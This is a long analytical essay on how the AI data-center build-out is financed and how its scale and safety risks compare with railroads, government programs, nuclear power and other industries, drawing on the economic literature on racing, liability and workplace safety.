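Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a company can use a data center without owning most of it or recording the debt. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. The two then set up a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold the project's assets and debts, and it borrowed $27 billion. The campus will have two gigawatts of capacity and cost about $30 billion. That price presumably excludes most of the chips, since Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply $26 billion for the buildings and power alone.

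Meta is the only tenant. It has agreed to five consecutive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, but may leave at each renewal. If it leaves, the owners put the property up for sale, and Meta must pay any shortfall between the sale price and a guaranteed minimum. Suppose the minimum is $20 billion and a buyer pays $12 billion. Meta would owe $8 billion, and the lenders would lose money only if Meta couldn't pay or if the guarantee didn't cover the whole debt. Without a guarantee, Blue Owl and Meta would lose their equity first, and the lenders would bear any further loss.

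Accounting rules let Meta leave both the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now, although it will certainly owe one or the other. The arrangement also costs more than an ordinary Meta bond would. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra interest at more than $5 billion over the life of the loan, and argues that Meta accepts this because stock investors value it more highly as a software company with few assets and little debt.

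Investors have also lent against chips, which are riskier collateral because they soon lose value as newer chips appear. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of loans for more than a gigawatt of Google-designed chips. A special-purpose company borrows the money, buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, guarantees a $30 billion portion of the debt, though the guarantee is reportedly capped at $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and is repaid last.

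If Anthropic stopped paying while the whole debt was outstanding, and the chips sold for $10 billion, the guaranteed lenders would get all of that money. Broadcom would pay them the other $20 billion they were owed. The unprotected lenders would get nothing, and because of this risk their debt pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the guaranteed debt.

Five other projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic. Fluidstack leases the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI concludes from these deals that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit the growth of AI computing in the near term. The deals show that investors will lend billions of dollars to equip a young company. But Broadcom backs 87% of the chip debt, so the loans reflect lenders' trust in Broadcom at least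 as much as their trust in Anthropic.

In a general slump, the losses would probably spread well beyond the AI companies' shareholders. The hyperscalers would have to find new customers or pay for empty capacity, and the guarantors would face claims while their own sales were falling. Insurers and other institutions that invest in the private credit funds could also lose money. The government promised to repay DuPont's costs at Hanford, but it has made no such promise to anyone here. Some states and localities do help by exempting data center equipment from sales tax.

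### The build-out as a share of national output

Dollar totals from different decades are hard to compare, so economists usually divide investment by national output. The table gives each build-out's average yearly cost as a share of US output. The first five figures are Van Nieuwerburgh's. The last two are each government program's total cost, from the Congressional Research Service and NASA, divided by US output over the same years, from the Commerce Department.

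| Build-out | Period | Average share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centers (forecast) | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Telecommunications and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | 0.2% |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | 0.2% |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost only about 0.4% of GDP, even in their peak years. Both were research programs with a single customer, whereas the other rows in the table describe networks that served much of the economy. Railroads are therefore a fairer comparison for AI data centers than the Manhattan Project is.

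The AI figure is a forecast that assumes developers will finish 183 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2032 and will have spent part of the cost of another 118 gigawatts, for a total of $10.3 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate in March was $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of output, so it rose by a quarter in six months. Shortages of power, chips or finance could lower it again.

Spending so far is lower. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts business spending on computers, telecommunications equipment and data center buildings at 2.5% of US output in the third quarter of 2026. That is about the railroads' average, but it includes ordinary office computers and phone networks. The same categories averaged 1.3% between 2009 and 2024, and the increase since then, about 1.2% of output, is a rough measure of the AI boom. By that measure, AI investment is several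 times the size of Apollo at its peak, about level with electrification, and half the size of the railroad boom.

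## Railroads as a dangerous technology paid for by investors

Railroads are the closest precedent for AI in the scale of private investment. They were also dangerous, with accidents killing about 2,000 American railroad workers a year in the mid-1890s. Private companies led the industry in both Britain and the United States, since investors supplied most of the money and company managers decided where to build and how to run the trains. Both governments tried to control the industry after it had begun to grow, and most of their attempts took years to have much effect.

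### Shares in Britain, bonds and land in America

In Britain, private investors supplied practically all the money. Promoters planned a line, sold shares in it, and asked Parliament for an act that would let them force landowners to sell. The law generally limited loans to about a quarter of a company's capital, so shareholders carried most of the risk. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives figures for the Railway Mania, the boom of the 1840s. The fourth column shows investment divided by Odlyzko's estimates of national output.

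| Year | Miles Parliament approved | Investment (£ million) | Share of British output | Miles in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 |

Spending peaked a year after approvals did, because each line took several years to build. By then traffic was already disappointing. Revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848, and share prices collapsed. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that had risen from £50 to £120 and were worth £20 at the end of 1849. Companies kept building because they had already spent so much that a small return on a finished line seemed better than nothing.

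American companies borrowed more, and governments helped them. Under the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, the federal government gave companies alternating one-mile sections of public land along their routes and made them 30-year loans. The companies then sold their own bonds against the same assets, according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025). The hope behind such grants, according to Illinois State Museum's *Development of Early Transportation Systems in the United States*, was that land sales would eventually repay the bonds and the stockholders would own a railroad that had cost them nothing.

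The American railroad network grew from 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872, and bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the construction boom, according to Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*. Schiffman (2001), in *Political-Legal Institutions and the Railroad Financing Mix, 1885-1929*, puts long-term debt at only 51% of railroad capital in 1890. But that figure comes from company accounts, and promoters sometimes gave bond buyers shares as a bonus, so bonds probably supplied more than 51% of the cash. Many of the buyers were European. Whitten, in *The Depression of 1893*, estimates that Britain supplied perhaps 75% of all foreign investment in the United States.

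### The defaults of 1873 and 1893

Heavy borrowing made American railroads fragile, because a company can skip a dividend in a bad year, but its creditors can take it to court if it skips an interest payment. By late 1872 barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies were paying dividends. The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast, but had raised only $14 million by early 1873. War between France and Prussia had unsettled European markets, and scandals had put investors off American railroads. Cooke made up the difference with his own bank's money, including deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. The bank failed in September 1873, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days. Within two years, Ahamed reports, a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest.

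The next great wave of failures began in 1893. That year courts took over more than 27,000 miles of railroad with almost $2 billion of capital, according to *Railroad Reorganization* (Daggett, 1908). In December the business weekly *Bradstreet's* reported that 24% of the country's railroad mileage was under court control.

The trains mostly kept running under a court-appointed receiver, who could stop paying interest while the creditors negotiated. In more than 90% of cases between 1867 and 1897, the receiver was one of the existing managers. *Off the Rails* (Cotter 2021) found that after 1873 receivers lacked the legal means to maintain operations fully. From 1872 some receivers raised cash by selling certificates that ranked ahead of the old bonds, but opponents challenged these in court until the Supreme Court upheld them in 1886. Schiffman cites a study of 57 receiverships between 1884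 and 1899 in which reorganization cut the companies' fixed annual payments by 35%. Investors bore that loss, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan, who managed the reorganizations, gained influence over the companies. By 1906, seven groups controlled two-thirds of American mileage.

Estimates of how much of the economy went into railroads range from about 2% to 20%, mostly because they measure different things. Advisor Perspectives' *AI Spending Boom Massive, Not Unprecedented* (2025) puts American railroad investment at an average of 2.4% of output in the 1870s and 1880s, and Ahamed puts it at 2.5%. For the peak in the early 1870s, Ahamed gives nearly 5% and Advisor Perspectives almost 6%. These smaller differences probably arise because nobody measured national output at the time and historians have had to reconstruct it. Whitten's figure of 15–20% is the railroads' share of all investment,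 which is a much smaller total than output. Odlyzko also gives 15–20% for the British boom of the 1840s, but that figure divides several years of spending by one year's output. How large AI spending looks beside the railroads depends a good deal on which figure a writer picks.

### Who died, and how often

Most of the available death rates are for workers. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, compares the two countries, in deaths per thousand workers per year:

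| Group and cause | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All railroad workers, Britain | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| All railroad workers, United States | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| Train crews, Britain | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| Train crews, United States | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| Train crews, coupling cars, Britain | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Train crews, coupling cars, United States | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
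| Train crews, working brakes, United States | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |

In 1889, about one in every 117 American train crew members died at work. British crews were about twice as safe that year and more than three times as safe by 1901. Aldrich writes that American railroads were comparatively dangerous for passengers too, but gives no passenger death rates.

Much of the American railroad work was dangerous because the lines mainly hauled freight. Freight crews had to step between moving cars to couple them and ride on the cars to work the brakes by hand. Many fell or hit bridges and other overhead obstructions.

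### Did thin finance make the lines dangerous?

Aldrich traces the rest of the difference to light traffic and high wages. A line with few trains could not earn back the cost of solid track and signals, so American companies built cheaply and used few signals, which led to many derailments and collisions. Accidents also cost employers little. Surveys of American industry around 1900 found that only about half of the families of workers killed on the job received any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

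The amounts invested fit this account. By 1850, British companies had invested about £37,000 per mile of line in service, or roughly $180,000 at the exchange rate of the time. The American lines that failed in 1893 had about $73,000 of capital per mile. The comparison is rough because the figures are four decades apart and British companies paid heavily for land and for hearings in Parliament. But American companies tended to overstate how much shareholders had put in, so the real difference may have been larger.

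This is good evidence that American companies spent less per mile, but much weaker evidence that dependence on investors made railroads dangerous, because British railroads relied even more heavily on private money and were safer. Evidence from within the United States is mixed. The Northern Pacific, which went bankrupt again in 1893, had air brakes on 75–80% of its freight cars by 1891, according to notes published by Stanford University. Its trains crossed the Rocky Mountains, where hand brakes were especially unreliable, so the air brakes may have paid for themselves. Companies also began buying automatic couplers after 1888, partly because the couplers made crews more productive. It seems that even a company short of money would buy safety equipment that saved it money, but that companies bought equipment that mainly saved lives only when a law required it or deaths cost them more.

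### Charters, inspectors and an option to buy

Parliament's earliest power over the railroads came from the companies' need for land. Committees held long hearings on each proposed line and could refuse it or attach conditions. This power took effect immediately but largely ended once Parliament had passed the act authorizing the line. Parliament used it leniently in 1846, approving more miles of railroad than Britain then had in service. In the United States, some states set up railroad commissions as early as the 1840s, mostly to improve safety, but Aldrich finds that they had few powers and little influence.

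From 1840 the Board of Trade, the British government's department for commerce, could send inspectors to examine a new line before it opened. From 1842 it could also delay the opening of an unsafe passenger line. The inspectors investigated accidents and published their findings, but they could not make a company follow their advice on a line already in service. Parliament did not give the Board power to require continuous brakes on passenger trains, or signaling that kept trains a safe distance apart, until 1889, after a collision near Armagh in Ireland killed about 80 people.

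An 1844 act gave the British government the option to buy any railroad line that Parliament approved from that year on, once 21 years had passed. The standard price was 25 times the line's average annual profit over the previous three years. The government never used the option, and it nationalized the railroads in 1948 under a new law.

### The commission that had to sue

American farmers complained mainly about prices. Shipping goods a short distance to market from a town with only one line could cost twice as much per unit of weight as shipping them farther between cities where railroads competed. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required reasonable rates, banned "undue or unreasonable preference", and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first federal regulatory agency.

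The Interstate Commerce Commission could investigate companies, call witnesses and issue rulings, but it had to sue in federal court if a railroad ignored them, as the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act* explains. The courts then narrowed its powers. By the end of the 1890s it did little more than collect statistics and make companies publish their rates, according to *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, a history of the law. Congress did not give it real authority over rates until 1906, 19 years after creating it.

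The ICC's first accident statistics, for 1889–1890, proved important because they showed how many crew members were dying while coupling and braking. Unions and some managers were already campaigning for better equipment. By then, George Westinghouse had adapted the air brake for long freight trains (in about 1887), and Ely Janney had developed an automatic coupler.

### The Safety Appliance Act of 1893

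In March 1893 Congress required railroads to fit automatic couplers and handholds to cars in interstate traffic. Each train also needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without hand brakes. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, the government delayed full enforcement until 1900 because the depression had left railroads unable to afford taking unequipped cars out of service. In April 1898 the Railroad Gazette reported that 127 companies had taken no steps to comply.

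The equipment clearly worked. Between 1889 and 1901 the American death rate from coupling fell by 55%, while in Britain, which had no such law, it fell by 21%. In February 1899 the president of the Board of Trade told Parliament that shunting accidents had killed 129 British railroad workers the year before. He was considering a bill to require automatic couplers, but agreed to consider dropping those clauses after a deputation objected, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard's *Automatic Couplings*.

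The American law's share of the improvement is harder to judge, since companies had begun fitting the equipment five years before it passed. Still, 127 companies had done nothing by 1898, which suggests that at least some needed to be forced. The law also dealt only with the dangers it named. Between 1895 and 1901, American crews' death rate from coupling and braking fell from 3.6 to 2.8 per thousand, but their death rate from everything else rose from 2.8 to 4.5. Part of that rise may be due to traffic, which was light during the depression and heavy by 1901.

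Congress took a broader approach in 1908 by making it easier for injured railroad workers and the families of those killed to win damages. A death that had cost a company perhaps $200 now cost about $2,000. Large companies set up safety departments and began looking for dangers that no law covered, and railroad workers' death rate fell steadily after 1910. Aldrich credits the higher cost of accidents with starting the long decline, though improving technology and lower staff turnover also helped.

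### The duty to serve every customer

A railroad is a common carrier, so unlike most businesses, it must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request. Under the ICC, it also had to offer fair, public prices and could not favor one customer over another, for example by giving a large oil company a secret discount. Railroad companies could still make a profit under these rules.

After 1906 the ICC could enforce this duty by controlling rates, and it held them down. Between 1910 and 1916 average rates fell by 0.3% a year while general prices rose by 4.8% a year. Schiffman calculates that railroads would have paid much higher dividends if their rates had kept up with inflation, and argues that low dividends made it hard for them to sell shares, which left them dependent on debt. The regulation that protected customers from the companies' power also weakened the companies' finances.

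Congress removed most of the price controls in the 1970s and 1980s, when many railroads were struggling. The duty to serve survived in a weaker form. Buck argues in *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* that deregulation made the railroads very profitable but left smaller communities and many customers with worse service, and that regulators could still use the duty to protect them.

### Government control from 1917 to 1920

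Private companies failed to coordinate rail traffic well enough for the First World War, so the federal government took control of the railroads on December 26, 1917. The companies still owned the track and trains, but the new US Railroad Administration decided how to run them. In return, the government guaranteed the companies payments based on their profits over the previous three years. Federal control was by far the fastest of these instruments because the government could give orders to the whole industry from the first day.

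Government management was also expensive. Operating costs rose by 24% a year and went from 71% to 86% of revenue. The government spent more on maintenance each year, but much of the increase went to higher wages and more expensive materials, and the war put heavy wear on the track and trains. When the companies took the railroads back in March 1920, they had to pay for large repairs. Not all of this was the fault of government management, since any owner would have faced wartime prices and traffic.

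### How far the comparison with AI holds

The financial risks of railroads apply fairly well to AI. Ahamed compares Cooke's use of short-term deposits to fund a railroad with the difficulties of private credit funds in 2026, and notes that AI companies are borrowing more as their plans grow. An important difference is that Microsoft, Google and the other hyperscalers earn large profits from other businesses, while a new railroad had no income until its trains ran.

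The American economy depends heavily on AI, as it once did on railroads. At times in the 1880s railroads took 90% of the country's rolled steel output, and Whitten considers the fall in railroad investment a major cause of the depression of 1893. EconoFact attributes a significant share of recent American growth to AI investment. When an industry the economy depends on is in trouble, it is hard to regulate, as the delay to the Safety Appliance Act showed.

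Railroad track is fixed in place and lasts for decades, much longer than AI chips. Kshirsagar points out in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that lines built in the 1880s were still useful in the 1920s. The public therefore kept the benefit of railroads whose investors had lost their money. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. That is probably too short, since the lenders who financed Anthropic's Google-designed chips expect five years of rent from them, but even five years is far less than the life of a railroad. The buildings and power connections, about a third of the cost of an AI campus, will last longer than the chips.

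The difference also matters for governments. Congress could take 19 years to give the ICC real power over rates because the railroads would still be there. A rule about AI hardware that took that long to work would apply to chips several generations newer than the ones its drafters had in mind. A government could take over a data center, as the United States took over the railroads, but a company could still run a copy of the same model in another country.

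A duty to serve all customers would also work differently for AI companies than for railroads. Brookings argues that if the government helps pay for AI infrastructure, the owners should have to offer it to everyone on fair terms. Kshirsagar warns that an AI company can see how customers use its models and may decide to compete with them, whereas a railroad could not easily see which farms were most profitable. But AI companies also turn away some customers and requests because they might cause harm, so a duty to serve would need exceptions, and someone would have to decide who qualified for them.

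Railroad accidents were frequent and local. Even the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, where emergency crews released hazardous chemicals, mainly harmed one town and its surroundings. Because thousands of workers died in similar ways, the Interstate Commerce Commission could count the deaths, find the most dangerous tasks and show Congress which equipment would help. Regulators could learn about common, limited AI failures in the same way, but they would have no similar record to study for a rare failure that did great harm in many countries at once.

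## Whether the source of money changes speed and safety

We might expect private money to make a dangerous technology less safe for two main reasons. Companies race one another and may cut precautions to get ahead, and a company can't lose more than it owns, however much harm it does. But governments race too, and they have their own ways to avoid paying for the harm they cause.

### The race model

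*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of teams competing to make the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is large, ability affects who wins more than risk-taking does.

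A team scores 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if the winning project ends in disaster. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, where a rival's success is as good for the team as its own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team expects to gain *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely for nothing. That costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens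 at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If *μ* is at least as large as *e* × *n*, every team chooses complete safety.

The paper also solves the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set to 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
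| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely here. So does more information about the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

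These formulas don't include the source of the teams' money, which can matter only by changing the number of teams or how much they mind losing (their enmity). Suppose five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are racing, and two hostile governments with an enmity of 1 take over their work. In the no-information case, *e* × *n* is 2 before and after, so the chance of disaster stays at 50%. If the companies' enmity had been 0.2, they would all have chosen complete safety, and the takeover would have raised the risk from zero to 50%.

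Nobody has measured enmity for companies or states. A company that loses the race may lose most of its value, but its owners and staff can still benefit from a rival's AI. A government that expects its rival to gain a military advantage from AI has more to fear from losing. Armstrong and colleagues write that their model also applies to other technology races, and they list building trust between nations among the ways to reduce enmity.

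The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that every team suffers fully from a disaster. Changing these assumptions can change the advice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a later model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of arms races and patent races. In that model, investment in safety can increase the total risk by encouraging teams to deploy less mature systems sooner, and closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. Both models work out the consequences of their assumptions, so neither is evidence about how real laboratories behave.

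Both public and private projects have moved quickly when they had plenty of money and a rival to beat, which supports the emphasis on rivalry. The Manhattan Project moved fast while American scientists feared a German bomb, and Apollo did so in a race with the Soviet Union. Companies have expanded their AI computing quickly while competing for customers.

### Firms that could not pay for the harm

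A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects the firm's behavior. The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of precautions plus the expected harm (the probability of an accident times the damage). A firm that must pay for any accident it causes makes the same calculation, except that it can't lose more than its assets. A firm with $30,000 in assets would lose the same amount whether an accident did $30,000 or $100,000 of damage.

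Suppose a precaution costs $500 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm by one percentage point. The reduction is worth $1 billion to society, so the firm should take the precaution. But if the firm has only $10 billion, it can lose no more than that, so the reduction is worth $100 million to it and it saves $400 million by skipping the precaution. The firm would need assets of at least $50 billion for the reduction to be worth what the precaution costs.

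Whether a precaution is worthwhile for a firm also depends on the legal rule. The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken proper care pays nothing. Suppose the precaution cuts the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%, and a court would count it as proper care. By taking it, the firm escapes the whole 2% risk of losing everything it has, so a firm with $25 billion would already find it worthwhile, though a firm with $10 billion still would not.

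Shavell also distinguishes taking too little care from doing too much of a dangerous activity. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because most of the possible loss would fall on other people. Congress has also limited what reactor owners would have to pay for such damage.

The richest AI companies are in a better position than the firm in the example. With the proceeds of its share sale, Anthropic should have about $250 billion on hand. It could pay for a $100 billion harm, at least on paper, though its suppliers and lenders would have claims on the same money. It would still be judgment-proof for a harm of $10 trillion. Cutting the chance of such a harm by one percentage point would be worth $100 billion to society but only about $2.5 billion to a company with $250 billion. The company would therefore buy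 cheap precautions and refuse many expensive ones that were worth the price to society.

None of Shavell's remedies is complete. Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay for expected harm through its premiums, but if the insurer can't see how careful the firm is, full coverage removes the firm's remaining reason to be careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same conclusion and warns that requiring either insurance or minimum assets could keep out firms with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers much more easily than whether an AI company has tested a model properly. Safety regulation avoids this problem, but its quality depends on how well the regulator knows what to require.

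### How governments avoid the cost

A national government can raise taxes to pay for damage that would bankrupt any company, but it can also refuse to pay. People can sue the US government only as far as Congress permits, and the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 keeps the government immune from claims over its officials' policy judgments. An agency that nobody can sue has even less financial reason to buy the $500 million precaution than the firm with $10 billion. If victims win compensation, taxpayers provide it, and the officials who skipped the precaution pay none of it themselves.

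Officials answer to legislators, voters and the press, who can put strong pressure on them. That pressure works only if people know what the officials are doing, and very few members of Congress knew about the atomic bomb project.

An agency may also have to follow another agency's rules, but governments are poor at punishing themselves. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, give several reasons. When a regulator fines a public agency, the money comes from the people the regulator is supposed to protect. Regulators can rarely close an agency either. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, could not realistically shut down the Navy. An agency also has political allies who can get it an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court cases over a dam that violated the Endangered Species Act, and then Congress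 exempted the dam. Konisky and Teodoro quote a 1977 essay by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, who concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible."

### Public and private violators

Konisky and Teodoro tested this argument on facilities that do much the same work under public and private owners. For air pollution, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For drinking water, they studied 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for such things as a facility's size, its past violations, local poverty and the state it was in. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, summarize the differences:

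| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Committing a high-priority clean air violation | 20% more likely |
| Getting a fine, among clean air violators | 20% less likely |
| Health violations, drinking water | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations, drinking water | 29% more |
| Formal enforcement, among drinking water violators | 3% less likely |

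The differences are smaller than they sound. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking the clean air rules in a given year, so 9% more is a difference of about one percentage point. Many of the drinking water violations were failures to take or report samples on time, though such failures are a fair sign of how well managers follow rules.

Ownership may not explain all of the difference. A town may run its own hospital or water system because no company wanted to, and that facility could be harder to run well. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions. In addition, most of the public power plants belonged to local governments, which have little in common with a national weapons laboratory.

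The study counts routine violations, so it provides very little evidence about how often either kind of owner causes a catastrophe. Its finding on fines is more useful for AI, because if a government took over frontier AI, any safety regulator would be overseeing another part of the same government, probably a powerful one.

### Nuclear reactors after price regulation

The best evidence on a technology that could cause a catastrophe comes from American nuclear power. From the late 1990s, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set prices to cover the utilities' costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept any profit. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

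*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at the reactors that were sold and at the others over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed equally at all reactors. After the sales, the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes (a sign of a malfunction), fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and their workers received less radiation. The size of the improvement is uncertain because such events are rare. But safety doesn't seem to have got worse, even though earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the sold reactors produced substantially more electricity.

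Hausman suggests that the profits explain the result. A reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so every day of operation earned the new owners a lot of money, and a safety problem could shut the plant for months. The utilities lost less from a shutdown because their prices covered their costs.

The study compares two ways of paying for electricity, and most of the sellers were private companies too, so it doesn't show that companies run reactors more safely than governments do. Hausman notes that no one can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so the study relies on the assumption that plants with fewer small incidents are less likely to have a large one. That is plausible, but it would not hold for a precaution that matters only in a catastrophe and never prevents an ordinary shutdown.

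The result also depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and AI companies have nothing comparable.

### Debt, earnings targets and injuries

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examined how financial pressure affects workers by matching injury records from individual American workplaces with their parent companies' accounts for 2002–2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), injuries were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher.

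Debt might not be the cause of the injuries, since bad managers could both run up debts and run unsafe plants. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and large swings in oil prices. Companies that gained cash generally had fewer injuries afterward, and companies that lost it had more. A one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow reduced injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. Since the three events affected different companies, it is hard to think of another single cause to explain all the results.

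Pressure from the stock market seems to have a similar effect. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) examined companies that met or only just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts. Managers at these companies are the most likely to have strained to reach the target. The injury rate there was about 12% higher than at other companies, according to the researchers' summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Injuries were more common where these companies had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where each employee had produced more.

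Caskey and Ozel also found that the link was weaker where injuries cost the company more. It was weaker in states with expensive workers' compensation, as Shavell's theory would predict, and in industries with strong unions. It was also weaker at companies with many government contracts, probably because governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. A government that is a large customer may therefore be able to make a private company safer without owning it.

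Evidence on how ownership affects safety is mixed. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety worsened at American coal mines under publicly listed companies, mainly at the mines where productivity rose the most. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting fall in injuries after private equity firms bought listed companies. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11% to 15%. Buyouts usually add a lot of debt to a company, so this finding does not fit a simple rule that more debt means more injuries. Outside scrutiny may also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, though managers also strain to meet analysts' forecasts.

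The most relevant study for AI may be about metal mines. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that when world metal prices rose, American mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules. Extra cash alone made the mines safer, but high prices also made each hour of lost production more expensive, and this effect was stronger. Frontier AI companies have raised enormous sums and their revenue is growing fast, so they resemble a mine in a boom more than a factory that is short of cash. They can afford precautions, but any delay is very expensive for them.

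Most workplace injuries are falls, strains and cuts, and a company can have few of them and still be badly prepared for a disaster. But injuries and disasters can share a cause. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and federal investigators blamed it partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. Workplace injuries also cost employers money through lost time, compensation and higher wages. An AI failure that harmed people outside the company might cost it less relative to the damage, so these studies could understate the effect of financial pressure on AI safety.

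### The nuclear weapons plants

In the American nuclear weapons complex, the government owned a dangerous technology, bought everything the plants made and supervised its own safety. Contractors ran the plants, but the government bore the costs and the risks. Until the mid-1980s the plants were largely free of outside environmental regulation.

Hanford made plutonium from 1944 to 1987. Its operators poured large volumes of liquid waste into the ground and stored the most dangerous waste in 177 underground tanks. The tanks held about 56 million gallons, and an estimated one million more had leaked out. In December 1949 the operators deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine into the air in a secret test of ways to detect Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind learned of it only in 1986.

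Immunity also protected the plants from fines. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past violations at its Fernald uranium plant. Later that year Congress changed hazardous waste law so that states could fine federal facilities.

The department has estimated in its accounts that cleaning up the rest of the complex will cost more than $500 billion, five times the harm in the Shavell example. Taxpayers will pay for it, and most of them were born after the government decided how to handle the waste. An AI company's shareholders would at least lose their own money before the public had to pay.

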